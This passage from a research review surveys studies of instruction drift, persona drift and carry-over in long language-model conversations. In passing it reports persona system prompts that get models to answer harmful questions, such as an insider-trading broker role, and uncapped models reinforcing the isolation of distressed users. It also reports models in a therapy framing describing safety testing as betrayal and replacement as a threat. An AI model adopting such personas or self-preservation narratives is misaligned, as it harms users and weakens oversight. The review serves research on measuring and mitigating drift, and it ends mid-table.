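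Attention weights show where a head draws information from, but not how much that information matters. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* measures a prompt's effect more directly, by putting the same human-written passage after two different prompts and comparing the model's activations at each token of the passage. Since the passage is identical, any difference in activations must come from the prompt.

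The difference shrank roughly as a power of the passage's length. In the last layer of Pythia-160m, a small research model, making the passage ten times longer reduced the difference to about 22% of its earlier size. In the same network before training, it fell only to about 44%, so training made the effect of the prompt fade faster. The rate hardly depended on how much the prompts differed: the difference shrank about as fast for two unrelated sentences as for prompts that differed by one word.

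The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, the trace must eventually shrink towards zero at a rate close to one over the length of the passage. For trained models, this guarantee applies only to passages far longer than any in the experiments, so it doesn't explain the measured rates.

To test whether dilution causes the trace to fade, the experiment increased attention to the prompt enough to cancel the expected loss. The decay exponent in the last layer, which is higher when the trace fades faster, fell from 0.65 to 0.25. An equally strong boost in attention to the start of the passage lowered it only to 0.53. Dilution therefore accounts for much of the fading in this model. However, the boost also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of its error in predicting text, by 16%.

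Attention weights are a poor guide to how large a trace the prompt leaves. Later tokens can absorb information from the prompt and pass it on, which the prompt's attention share doesn't capture. Trained models also put a lot of weight on certain tokens, such as the first one in the context, that carry no specific information about the prompt. Since a system prompt comes first, the attention share Li and colleagues measured may include some of this weight.

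A prompt can also keep influencing a model through the text the model has already produced. In a small test, the models wrote freely for 512 tokens, and a simple classifier then predicted from the latest text which of two prompts the model had been given. It could no longer distinguish prompts that differed in detail, phrasing or genre, but it identified the prompt's language 81% of the time for one model and 84% for another (guessing would give 50%). In the activations, the trace of the language faded almost as fast as the traces of the other differences. An instruction to reply in French may therefore last mainly because the earlier replies are in French.

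The activation measurements come from models processing encyclopedia text. These models have at most 1.5 billion parameters and no chat training, so a model trained to prioritise system prompts may behave differently.

### The Assistant Axis

*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* follows what remains of a prompt, whereas *The Assistant Axis* measures how far a model has moved from its default persona. The researchers gave Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B system prompts for 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and asked each model 240 questions in each role. They averaged the activations for the replies in each role and for the replies in the default persona. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average for the roles the model fully adopted to the average for the default persona.

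The researchers also looked for the direction along which the roles differed most, without specifying which persona was the default. In the middle layer of each model, this direction was close to the Assistant Axis, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 (1 would mean the same direction). Consultants and reviewers were near the default end, and ghosts and bards were at the other.

The models drifted in therapy-like conversations and discussions about AI, but not in coding or writing. Three other models played the users in these tests, with 100 conversations for each of the four subjects, and the models under test had no system prompt.

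The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the models near their default. Emotional disclosures and demands that the models describe their own experience moved them away from it. The models' position therefore seems to depend heavily on the current request, as well as on the earlier conversation. The two are hard to separate because each message also depends on the conversation so far.

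One conversation shows how a persona can fade when the user asks for ordinary help. The user's first message told Qwen to act as a broker of inside information for illegal trading. Qwen's activations moved away from the default, then further away when the user asked about the character's background, and moved back when the user asked for practical explanations. Qwen had been answering harmful questions consistently, but once its activations returned to the normal range, it refused a question about fake passports in half of the repeated runs.

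The researchers then limited the movement with a method they call activation capping. Let *h* be the activation at one layer, *v* the Assistant Axis and τ a minimum value. The method replaces *h* with:

*h* − *v* × min(*h*·*v* − τ, 0)

The formula changes an activation only if its value along the axis is below a minimum, τ. It then raises that value to τ and leaves every other direction unchanged. τ was set at the 25th percentile of values from a large sample of replies, which was close to the default persona's average. The formula was applied to eight layers of Qwen and 16 layers of Llama.

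They tested the cap on 1,100 pairs of a harmful question and a system prompt assigning a persona likely to answer it. Without the cap, the models gave harmful replies to 65% to 89% of these, depending on the model. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They also replayed several conversations in which uncapped models had reinforced the isolation of simulated users in distress. With the cap, the models encouraged these users to seek support from other people.

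This is good evidence that the axis affects behaviour and doesn't merely correlate with it. But capping protects the default persona, not the developer's instructions. In the main test, the system prompt contained the harmful personas, so capping worked by making persistent context less effective. It might also weaken a developer's instruction to stay in character as a vampire.

A direction that researchers find in short exchanges may also change meaning in long ones. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model can represent the same information as factual at the start of a conversation and non-factual by the end. Pushing the activations along the same direction could also have very different effects at different points in the conversation. A low reading on the Assistant Axis at turn 15 may therefore mean something slightly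 different than it would at turn 1.

### Testing dilution against outweighing

Papers often run the two explanations together. *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, for example, describes attention decay as a process in which the conversation gradually outweighs the instruction. But the explanations make different predictions about what happens when other text comes between an instruction and the next question. For a system prompt that asks for French, they are:

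| Text after the instruction | Dilution | Outweighing |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 tokens of neutral text | Less French | No change |
| Twenty very short English replies | Little change | Less French |
| 20,000 tokens of French replies | Less French | More French |

The simplest form of dilution, in which only context length matters, is clearly wrong. If it were right, the attention share would fall during each reply, but Li and colleagues found that it didn't. A new rule would also be weak whenever the context was already long, but in *SEQUOR*, models followed a rule given at turn 41 about as well as one given at turn 1. In a more plausible form, instructions lose attention as they get further from the current question.

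Evidence from neutral text is mixed. In Gamage's padding control, neutral text had less effect than text about cloud computing in one model and no effect in the other. Gamage also found that the number of tokens in the context, but not the number of turns, predicted failures across about 4,000 trials. The extra tokens included the cloud-computing text and the models' own replies, so this result doesn't separate length from content, though it seems to favour dilution.

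*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) added unrelated tasks to prompts that contained formatting instructions. Compliance with those instructions fell in all three models it tested, typically to between 67% and 87%. None of the tasks contradicted the formatting rules, so contrary instructions can't explain the drop. But a second task differs from neutral filler because the model has to do it, and it may call for its own format.

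Content affects the activations even when length doesn't change. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* found that the trace of the prompt faded faster in the deeper layers when the passage was coherent than when the same kind of sentences came in random order. In the last layer of Pythia-1b, the decay exponent for a one-word change in the prompt was 0.60 with coherent text and 0.48 with shuffled sentences. The paper suggests that coherent text gives the model more relevant recent material to attend to, but it didn't test this.

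*ContextEcho* (2026) found persona drift in long coding sessions across 23 models from ten organisations, although the amount of drift varied greatly. Replacing the earlier turns with a summary didn't reliably reverse the drift. If length were the main cause, making the context much shorter should have helped. A summary can preserve the content and tone that caused the drift, so this result fits the outweighing explanation better.

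In *The Assistant Axis*, coding conversations caused little drift, which does not necessarily contradict the results of *ContextEcho*. Those conversations had at most 15 turns, while *ContextEcho* followed some sessions for up to 1,500 steps. *ContextEcho* also scored behaviour rather than activations.

The models in *The Assistant Axis* drifted without any system prompt, so dilution of a written instruction can't explain their drift, which depended on the subject of the conversation. But a default persona comes from training, and it may fade for different reasons than an instruction in the context does.

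In Zhu and Yuan's tests, models could often state a rule that they had just broken. This rules out the most extreme form of dilution, in which the model can no longer use the instruction at all. A milder form is still possible, because asking about a rule draws the model's attention to it. Outweighing would also produce this gap between stating a rule and following it, since a model can have full access to a rule and still follow a stronger influence.

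The course of the decline doesn't distinguish dilution from outweighing either, because drift could level off under both. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift did level off instead of growing without limit. Under dilution, each extra thousand tokens takes away less attention than the thousand before. Under outweighing, each contrary example may add less than the last, as in the belief-dynamics model.

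The content of a conversation seems to matter more than its length, at least for larger models. The clearest evidence for dilution comes from very small models. The two explanations may also describe parts of the same process, because contrary text can influence a reply only if the model attends to it, which leaves less attention for the instruction. Neutral text is therefore the most informative test, since it can take attention without favouring any other behaviour.

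If the length of the context causes the drift, a developer can delete old tool output and leave the dialogue alone. Deleting tool output will do little if the cause is content, and the developer would have to remove or rewrite the replies that broke the instruction.

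## What a one-off input leaves behind

Removing or rewriting old replies can only help if those replies affect later ones. Long-conversation tests can't show whether they do, because the standing instruction stays in the context and its effect is mixed with that of the old replies. Carry-over experiments test this more directly. For example, if a user asks for one answer in French and then continues in English, carry-over would make French more likely in the later answers.

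### A conversation as a two-state chain

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, looked for carry-over in three behaviours: hallucination (giving a wrong answer to a factual question), refusal (declining a request) and sycophancy (deferring to how confident the user sounded). They used two datasets per behaviour, and for each dataset they ran 100 conversations of 20 turns with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. A program labelled each reply by searching for the correct answer or for telltale phrases. In a manual check of 900 replies, 6.5% of the labels were wrong.

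The researchers treated each conversation as a Markov chain, a process in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current state. Here the two states are "shows the behaviour" and "doesn't show it". For SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that models should mostly refuse, the average probabilities were:

| | Next reply refuses | Next reply doesn't refuse |
|---|---|---|
| After a refusal | 0.90 | 0.10 |
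| After a reply that didn't refuse | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The trace, the sum of the diagonal from top left to bottom right, measures carry-over. Here it is 0.90 + 0.67 = 1.57. If the previous reply made no difference, the two rows would be identical and the trace would be exactly 1. If the model never changed its behaviour, the trace would be 2. Subtracting 1 gives the gap between the rows, so a refusal was 57 percentage points more likely after another refusal than after a reply that wasn't a refusal.

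The average trace across the six datasets was 1.31. It was about 1.6 for refusal and 1.1 for hallucination, with sycophancy in between. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had traces between 0.99 and 1.40 on the hallucination and sycophancy datasets. The researchers didn't test these two models on refusal.

A high chance of repeating a behaviour isn't enough to show carry-over. On Natural Questions, a factual dataset, another wrong answer followed 74% of wrong answers, but a wrong answer also followed 62% of right ones. Simhi and colleagues describe the repeated errors as hallucinations reinforcing later ones, but the 74% figure is high mainly because the questions were hard for the models.

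The trace also shows roughly how long the effect lasts. In a two-state chain, the gap left by the first reply shrinks by the same factor at every turn. For SORRY-Bench, the gap would be 57 points at the next reply, then 32, 19 and 11. The effect may fade more slowly in real conversations, because replies two and three turns back also had a small influence.

The researchers then compared the traces with activity inside the three open-weight models. They averaged the activations at the start of replies that showed a behaviour, did the same for replies that didn't, and measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was 34 to 67 degrees for refusal and 6 to 14 degrees for hallucination. Across the 18 combinations of model and dataset, larger angles went with larger traces, with a correlation of 0.78. The researchers call this a "geometric trap" but acknowledge that the correlation doesn't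 show causation. Both measures are high for refusal and low for hallucination, which could account for much of the correlation.

### Repetition without carry-over

A more basic problem with the traces is that Simhi and colleagues arranged the questions so that each resembled the one before. A model may refuse two similar requests in a row simply because it would refuse either in a separate conversation.

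This can produce a large trace even in a model that ignores its history. Suppose half the conversations are about topics on which the model refuses 90% of requests, and the other half are about topics on which it refuses 30%. If the model has just refused a request, the conversation is probably about the first kind of topic. Across all conversations, the model therefore refuses 75% of requests that follow a refusal and 37.5% of those that don't, which gives a trace of 1.375.

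Two further tests in the paper are relevant to this objection. In one, the researchers shuffled the questions so that neighbouring ones were unrelated. In the other, which used only Llama, they compared replies to the same question after a reply that showed the behaviour and after one that didn't. The last column of the table adds the two probabilities they published for each dataset.

| Dataset | Similar questions | Shuffled questions | Same question, Llama only |
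|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination: Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Hallucination: TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Refusal: SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Refusal: Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy: user unsure but right | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy: user confident but wrong | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |

Shuffling lowered the average trace from 1.31 to 1.06. Simhi and colleagues conclude that carry-over depends on a coherent topic. But the trace would also fall if similar questions had caused most of the repetition. Shuffling removes both the similarity and the coherence, so it can't show which of them mattered.

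A fresh-context control, which the paper doesn't report, could separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the conversation history. The experimenter would ask the same questions in the same order, each in a new conversation, and calculate the trace from those replies. For SORRY-Bench, a trace near 1.57 would mean that the questions explained the whole effect, while a trace near 1 would mean that the history did.

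The test with the same question, which comes closest to filling the gap, suggests that history has a small effect on refusal and sycophancy and almost none on hallucination. For refusal, the excess over 1 is 0.17 and 0.05, compared with almost 0.6 in the main results. The two sets of figures cover different models and selections of questions, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but similar questions probably account for most of the repetition.

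History makes some difference, however. The models always chose the most probable next token, so the same input should produce the same reply. Yet when a question came up in several conversations, Llama sometimes showed the behaviour and sometimes didn't. Depending on the dataset, this happened for 9% to 33% of repeated questions in the conversations on similar topics and 8% to 25% in the shuffled ones. The earlier conversation must have changed those replies, though not necessarily by making the model repeat itself.

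### The same message after different conversations

A stronger design keeps the current message fixed and varies only what came before. *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning et al., 2026) used this design to study personal disclosures, graded from public facts about the user to emotional vulnerability. A language model wrote the user's side of the conversations, playing 42 characters. Conversations that became steadily more personal were paired with ones that stayed deeply personal throughout, and conversations that became less personal were paired with ones that stayed shallow. The researchers then added the same test messages to both conversations in each pair.

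In tests of 26 behaviours in four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, 119 of 832 comparisons (14.3%) differed significantly with the conversation history, after a correction that should keep false positives to about 5% of the differences found. The history most often affected whether the model accepted the user's account of events or challenged it. In one example, the user mentioned focusing on work and climbing. After a conversation that had gradually become personal, Qwen3-32B called this "a really smart and protective way to manage your energy". After one that had been deeply personal from the start, it described the same activities as a "shield" against the user's real feelings.

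A single intimate disclosure had little effect. When the researchers changed how personal the deepest disclosure was but kept overall exposure the same, only 5 of 416 comparisons differed in one test and 8 of 416 in another. Moving it to a different point also made little difference. But when they changed both the depth and the number of deeply personal turns, 85 of 416 comparisons differed. Kwok and colleagues attribute this to accumulated exposure, though they can't separate depth, duration and recency. Their explanation is still tentative, because raising the average depth while keeping the deepest disclosure and its position fixed changed only 10 of 1,248 comparisons.

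The effects outlasted the personal part of the conversation. Immediately after the user's most personal disclosures, 38 measures differed from those in a conversation that had stayed shallow. After four more shallow turns, 30 of them still did, and the median difference was 58% of its original size. Some of that decline may be a statistical artefact, because the researchers followed only the differences that were significant at first, which tends to select some that were large by chance.

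Carry-over of this kind can be appropriate when the earlier information is still relevant. In one conversation, the user mentioned having panic attacks while working on a project. Several practical messages later, the user needed to find the project's marking criteria, and GPT-5.6 Sol advised them to stop and ask an adult for help if the search brought on another attack.

An unrelated earlier chat can also change a model's performance, even though it gives the model no behaviour to copy. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context*, Hankache, Acheampong and colleagues (2025) gave six models difficult science questions, either alone or after chats on other subjects. GPT-4o answered 52.4% correctly with no earlier conversation, 45.3% with about 4,000 tokens of context and 45.8% with 64,000. Claude Haiku's accuracy hardly changed. Most of the losses came within the first 4,000 to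 16,000 tokens. These are older models, but the experiment includes the fresh-context control that the Markov study lacks.

### Keeping the history or starting again

Another way to measure carry-over is to ask the same series of questions with and without the accumulated transcript. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2026) questioned ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as if the models were therapy clients. The models often described their training as a difficult childhood, safety testing as betrayal, and replacement by a newer model as a constant threat. The researchers scored the answers for 11 such motifs without seeing which condition each answer came from.

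Of 200 sessions, half kept the transcript as usual and half put every question into a fresh context. The motif score in the sessions with resets was 96.4% of the score in those with full history, so history can't have created the pattern, although it did amplify it. With full history, the number of motifs per answer rose by 0.044 with each question. With resets it fell by 0.037, presumably because the later questions were less likely to prompt motifs.

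The figure for the whole session includes the early questions, when there was little history to remove. On question 11, which followed some questions on other topics, answers in the reset condition had 75.2% as many motifs as those with full history. ChatGPT and Grok differed clearly between the two conditions there, but Gemini produced many motifs in both.

The first answers averaged 2.33 motifs in both conditions, so the models produced these stories without any build-up. The averages could differ only by chance, because neither condition had any history yet. But every session had a framing, with half presenting the questions as therapy and half as an ordinary interview about the model's life. The therapy framing raised the motif score by 0.50 standard deviations, while full history raised it by 0.13, which could be chance. The resets removed the transcript but presumably not the framing,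 which each fresh context would have needed to include. In the terms used for other experiments, the framing was persistent context.

Resets can have much larger effects when a model is stuck. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026), models repeatedly revised a text after receiving exact feedback and sometimes fell into a loop. From the same point in the loop, the experimenters let the model continue either with its earlier drafts and feedback or without them. Removing this history raised the chance of leaving the loop at the next step by 42.2 percentage points for a Llama model and 49.2 for a GLM model.

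This benefit didn't appear on every task. In nine other combinations of model and task, the effect of a reset ranged from a 36.0-point improvement to a 60.6-point decline. A model that left the loop didn't necessarily finish the task. Earlier drafts can keep a model repeating itself, but they can also record what has already failed.

### Beliefs carried into a later task

The previous experiments mostly measured what models said. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) tested whether an argument about one subject changes how a model does an unrelated task, an effect they call persuasion propagation. The model, usually GPT-4.1-nano, first stated its position on a question such as whether social media companies should be liable for users' posts. It then read an argument for the opposite position, and the researchers asked it to agree or disagree, restate the position and name something it would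 consider in future. It then researched a topic on the web, such as ways to stop smoking, and wrote a report.

The researchers mainly compared against a neutral conversation with the same number of turns. They also ran the task with no earlier conversation.

| Earlier conversation | Searches | Different pages visited |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.51 | 4.62 |
| Neutral | 2.47 | 4.22 |
| Persuasive | 3.13 | 5.24 |

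The agent made 0.66 more searches and visited about one more page after the persuasive conversation than after the neutral one. The 95% confidence interval for the searches runs from 0.02 to 1.30, so the effect is only just distinguishable from zero. On most measures of web activity, the persuaded agent was also closer than the neutral one to the agent with no earlier conversation. For example, it visited 2.42 different websites, compared with 2.47 with no conversation and 2.08 after the neutral one. Part of the apparent effect of persuasion may therefore come from the neutral conversation.

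It is also unclear whether a change of belief was responsible, because web activity was higher after a persuasive argument whether or not the model had changed its stated position. Combinations of persona and argument style that changed the model's position more often didn't reliably produce larger changes in how it did the task.

In a separate experiment, Jeong and colleagues skipped the conversation and wrote a position into the context just before the task. This had the opposite effect. After a stated belief, the agent made 3.18 searches and visited 4.38 pages, compared with 4.35 searches and 5.27 pages after a neutral statement. A stated disbelief barely changed either number. The experiments show that irrelevant earlier text can alter an agent's behaviour, but they don't support a general rule that a new belief makes it search more or less.

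The new position often lasted longer than the argument's immediate effect. The researchers asked the models about it again after eight unrelated questions. GPT-4.1-nano had changed its position and kept the new one in 63% to 69% of trials with persuasion, depending on the style of argument, but also in 52% of trials without any persuasive tactic. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure without persuasion was 87%, higher than with any of the arguments. Some of these changes therefore reflect unstable answers to controversial questions rather than persuasion.

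*Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, 2026) reports how long several kinds of inserted text affected Llama 3.1 8B. At turn 10, preferences and instructions still had an effect in all ten trials, while a persona's effect had fallen from 90% to 10%. With ten trials, the true rate for a preference could be as low as 72%. False facts had no effect on Llama by turn 10, but two Qwen models continued to use them.

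These results don't show that a preference mentioned once in a chat will last for ten turns. Wang's methods included adding text to the system prompt, which normally stays in the context for every reply. In *SEQUOR*, a cleaner test, the most consistent model followed a rule from the user's first message almost as well at turn 50 as at the start. But the user had asked for the rule to apply to every reply, so this wasn't unintended carry-over, where a request about one reply affects later ones.

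### How one input becomes many examples

A single message can affect later replies directly, because it stays in the transcript, and indirectly, because the model's own replies act as further examples. If a user asks for one answer in French and the model also answers a later question in French, the context contains the request and two French answers. A reply in English would weaken the pattern.

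To test the second route, experimenters have to change the model's replies but not the user's messages. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a simple addition task. The prompt listed words, each with a number. At every turn the user gave one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen proportion of errors.

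The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. The models were making new mistakes, not just carrying forward an incorrect total, because the scoring compared each new total with the previous one even if the previous one was wrong. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect after 100 turns with a correct history, but they also did worse when the history contained errors.

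Reasoning before each answer did help. Qwen3 models that reasoned were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the error rate, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Removing the earlier turns also reduced the effect in models that didn't reason.

Reasoning isn't a complete remedy, though. *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave models an incorrect attempt at a problem and looked at the cases in which they recognised that it was wrong. Features of the attempt still generally influenced their solutions to the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24. Nemotron models partly recovered, and some did better than they had without the attempt. But gpt-oss-20b, which also reasons before it answers, remained much less accurate. Recognising an error and avoiding its influence seem to be separate abilities.

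Models also repeat specific mistakes. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open-weight models on multiple-choice science questions after the user or the assistant had given wrong answers. When the models answered wrongly, they repeated a wrong answer from the context more than 75% of the time. If one of three wrong options had already been given, choosing among them at random would repeat it 33% of the time. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, which would raise that figure, but the models also repeated mistakes they were initially unlikely to make.

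Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, looked for the same problem in real conversations. A judge model examined 729 replies by GPT-5.2 and found unwanted influence from earlier replies in 14.3% of them. In a similar example, a user asked for code that plotted data with one method and later asked for another method. The new code kept a setting from the first method, which caused a bug. When the researchers removed the earlier reply, the code was correct.

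To rule out context length as the cause, they took 96 of the affected replies and replaced all the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. The judge then found no unwanted influence in any of the 96. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an error can't carry over from a reply that is no longer there, and some of the problems might have disappeared if GPT-5.2 had answered again with the original history. A control that repeated the replies with that history would show how many.

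Better evidence comes from maths problems that the user reveals a piece at a time. Models do worse on these than when they get the whole problem at once, partly because they guess at missing details and then rely on their guesses. Huang and colleagues kept all the user's messages but replaced the model's replies with a short placeholder. Accuracy partly recovered, so the replies had caused some of the loss.

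In the real conversations, the same replacement lowered the quality of later answers only slightly, and replacing each reply with a one-sentence summary often improved it. A follow-up such as "change the second paragraph" needs the original reply, but 36.4% of the users' later messages made sense on their own. For many requests, a developer could therefore remove most of the second route and keep what the user said.

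### What a new conversation erases

A new conversation removes both routes, because it contains none of the old messages, replies, tool results or hidden reasoning. Unless the product adds stored memory, the model replies as if the earlier conversation had never happened.

Telling a model to disregard its earlier replies is much less reliable. Halfway through some of their therapy sessions, Khadangi and colleagues contradicted the model's stories and gave a plain technical account of its training. The number of motifs didn't detectably fall. In other sessions, they told the model not to treat its earlier statements as memories and to answer the remaining questions afresh. Motifs fell by 0.67 per answer but didn't disappear. In both cases the old answers were still in the context, and the contradiction also repeated words such as "punishment", which may have prompted more motifs.

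A behaviour can also return in a new conversation because it is the model's default, and starting over removes only what the earlier conversation added. A model that refuses a request by default will refuse it again, and the models in the therapy study produced similar stories after every reset.

An agent's actions can have consequences outside the conversation. If a coding agent deletes the wrong file, clearing its transcript removes the record of the mistake but doesn't bring the file back. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) varies the record while the consequence persists, and finds that removing the record is harmful. The paper describes existing repair methods that avoid a mismatch between the context and the environment by returning both to the same earlier checkpoint.

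## Repeating instructions during a conversation

If a model stops replying in French as instructed, a developer can remind it by adding the instruction to the context again, then either leave the new copy in the transcript or delete it after one reply. An occasional reminder may be enough if the French replies it produces keep the model replying in French after the reminder is deleted. Otherwise, the developer has to keep repeating it.

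### Reminders that last for one reply

In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues tested transient reminders in 1,200 simulated conversations. One model played a student with high or moderate symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and another played a friend asking about the school day. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played the student in some of the conversations. Each conversation had 28 messages, 14 from each side.

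After every four messages, the same four models rated the student's behaviour on 18 symptoms from a clinical questionnaire, the Conners' Adult ADHD Rating Scales. The researchers averaged the models' ratings for each symptom and added up the averages, which gave a score from 0 to 54 at each of seven checkpoints.

Some conversations had no reminders. In others, the software repeated the full persona description or gave a two-sentence reminder to follow the persona in the system prompt. It did this either after checkpoints 2, 4 and 6 or whenever the score had moved more than about four points from its value at the first checkpoint. In a final condition, a monitor model wrote a correction whenever the score had moved that far, based on which symptoms the student was now showing too little or too much.

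| Reminder | Mean score at first checkpoint | Mean score at last checkpoint | Reduction in rate of later decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short, scheduled | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short, triggered | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona, scheduled | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona, triggered | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Tailored correction, triggered | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Every kind of reminder slowed the decline, but none stopped it. The percentages cover only the period after checkpoint 2, when reminders could first have an effect. Without reminders, the score fell by about 2.4 points per checkpoint then, or 12 points in all. It had already fallen eight points by checkpoint 2, which is why even the conversations with tailored corrections ended well below their starting score.

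Triggered reminders had no detectable overall advantage over scheduled ones, although the software usually gave more triggered reminders. Repeating the full persona worked slightly better than giving the short reminder, but the difference wasn't significant for either the high-intensity or the moderate-intensity persona alone.

The result for tailored corrections is harder to interpret. The monitor received ratings for the same 18 symptoms that made up the final score, so its corrections could raise that score without improving the student's portrayal more generally. It also had access to what the two had just been discussing. No condition gave tailored corrections on a fixed schedule.

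The scores may also overstate how much of the persona was lost. The judges saw only four messages at a time, so a student who early on described losing homework might score lower later simply because the conversation had moved to another subject.

### How quickly a reminder wears off

The software inserted each reminder as a user message for the student's next reply, then removed it. Each checkpoint covered two of the student's replies, so a reminder was in the context for only one of them.

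With scheduled short reminders, the score fell by an average of 0.55 points between checkpoints with a reminder in between and 4.77 points without one. With the full persona, it rose by 0.82 points with a reminder and fell by 5.19 without one. A reminder therefore kept the score roughly steady until the next checkpoint, and then the decline resumed.

Leins and colleagues present these figures as descriptive, partly because the intervals without a reminder include the steep initial fall. If that fall was about eight points, as in the conversations with no reminders, the score still fell by more than three points in each later interval without a reminder. That is faster than the usual 2.4, as one would expect if the score was also losing what the previous reminder had added.

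A follow-up experiment, which used new conversations with five scheduled reminders instead of three, supports this finding. At checkpoint 6, when only the five-reminder conversations had just received a reminder, their scores were 3.4 points higher with the short reminder and 4.6 points higher with the full persona. At checkpoint 7, when both sets of conversations had just received one, the gaps were only 1.3 and 0.3 points. The extra reminders had little lasting benefit, even though the replies they had influenced were still in the transcript.

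No condition left the reminders in the transcript, so the study can't show whether keeping them there would have made their effect last longer. *ContextEcho* tested a short exchange that stayed in the transcript of coding sessions where models had drifted from their usual assistant style. The exchange told the model it was an AI assistant without preferences and showed it how to format an answer. It restored the assistant style almost completely in nearly all the models, and the effect didn't detectably fade over the periods tested.

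That is an easier task, because models had to return to their default rather than keep up a persona. The effect also may not depend much on the exchange's content. On several formatting tasks, an exchange with the same structure but no persona reminder worked just as well.

If reminders wear off quickly, they should work best immediately before the model needs them. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, an agent whose software inserts short reminders just before the steps where the agent tends to go wrong. In early tests, the agent complied noticeably more often when the reminders were labelled as user messages than when they were labelled as system messages.

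### Drift as an equilibrium

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, in *Drift No More?*, offer a mathematical model of drift and reminders. At each turn *t*, they compare the probabilities that a test model assigns to possible next tokens with those of GPT-4.1, which has the same conversation and the original goal in its context. The difference between the two, *D*ₜ, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. It changes from turn to turn as follows:

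*D*ₜ₊₁ = *D*ₜ + *g*(*D*ₜ) + *η*ₜ − *δ*ₜ

Here *g* is the systematic tendency to drift or recover, *η* is random variation, and *δ* is the effect of a reminder. The equilibrium, *D*\*, is the divergence at which the expected change is zero. To estimate it, the researchers fit a straight line to the changes:

*D*ₜ₊₁ − *D*ₜ = *a* + *bD*ₜ + noise

Setting the average change to zero gives *D*\* = −*a*/*b*.

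Suppose, with invented numbers, that *a* is 10 and *b* is −0.5, so the equilibrium is 20. A single reminder that lowers the divergence by 8 brings it to 12, but over the next three turns it climbs back to 16, 18 and 19. A reminder of the same strength on every turn would lower the equilibrium itself to 4. In this model, reminders have a lasting effect only if they keep being repeated.

The researchers estimated the equilibrium in eight-turn conversations. The model had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user asked for conflicting changes, such as a more conversational tone. Reminders at turns 3 and 6 lowered the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B from 20.4 to 17.6, but the estimate for Llama-3.1-70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7.

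These estimates are weak evidence for an equilibrium. The fitted equation multiplies any gap between the divergence and its equilibrium by 1 + *b* at each turn. With reminders, *b* was −2.44 for Llama-3.1-8B, so the gap would switch sign and grow by 44% every turn, and the divergence would never settle at its estimated equilibrium of 17.6.

For Llama-3.1-70B, *b* was close to −1 with and without reminders. A slope of about −1 would also result if the divergence at each turn were a random number around a fixed average, since a high value is usually followed by a lower one, so no force pulling the model back towards its goal is needed to explain it. An eight-turn conversation also has only seven turn-to-turn changes.

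A more realistic test gives better evidence that reminders help. Three models played customers with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard or booking a flight. Reminders at turns 4 and 7 reduced their average divergence by 6% to 12%. A judge model also rated how well they kept to their goal and character. The ratings were 2.7 to 2.9 out of 5 without reminders and 3.3 to 3.4 with them.

### Why drift can level off in one study and continue in another

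Drift levelled off in Dongre and colleagues' experiments, while the ADHD score kept falling until the end of the conversation. These results need not conflict. Dongre and colleagues measure a test model's divergence from GPT-4.1, which stays the same if both models move away from the goal in the same way. The ADHD study compares each student with its own earlier behaviour, so it would detect such a change.

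The conversations also differ. Leins and colleagues suggest that in a task such as booking a flight, the other speaker's questions keep bringing up the goal. The student's friend never restated the persona.

The ADHD score can't fall below zero, so it must level off eventually. If it kept falling by 2.4 points per checkpoint, it would go from 7.6 to zero in just over three more checkpoints. The persona may therefore have an equilibrium too, but one where almost nothing of it remains. Even if drift has a limit, that limit may not be acceptable, and neither study ran long enough to find where the persona would settle.

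### Repetition against contrary examples

The replies already in the transcript can also weaken a reminder's effect. In *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026) varied the reminders and the replies independently. They tested four models from the Gemma and Llama 3 families on 28 rules, such as starting every reply with "Indeed" or never using the word "hate". These models are now old, and the rules were always in user messages rather than a system prompt.

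The researchers filled each conversation with ready-made questions and answers. They either left the answers unedited or edited them so that all followed the rule or all broke it. The user stated the rule in every message, only in the first, or not at all. The table shows how often Llama 3 70B followed the rule in its reply to the final question in 50-turn conversations.

| Earlier replies | Rule never stated | Rule stated once | Rule in every user message |
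|---|---|---|---|
| All broke the rule | 8.6% | 16.1% | 31.4% |
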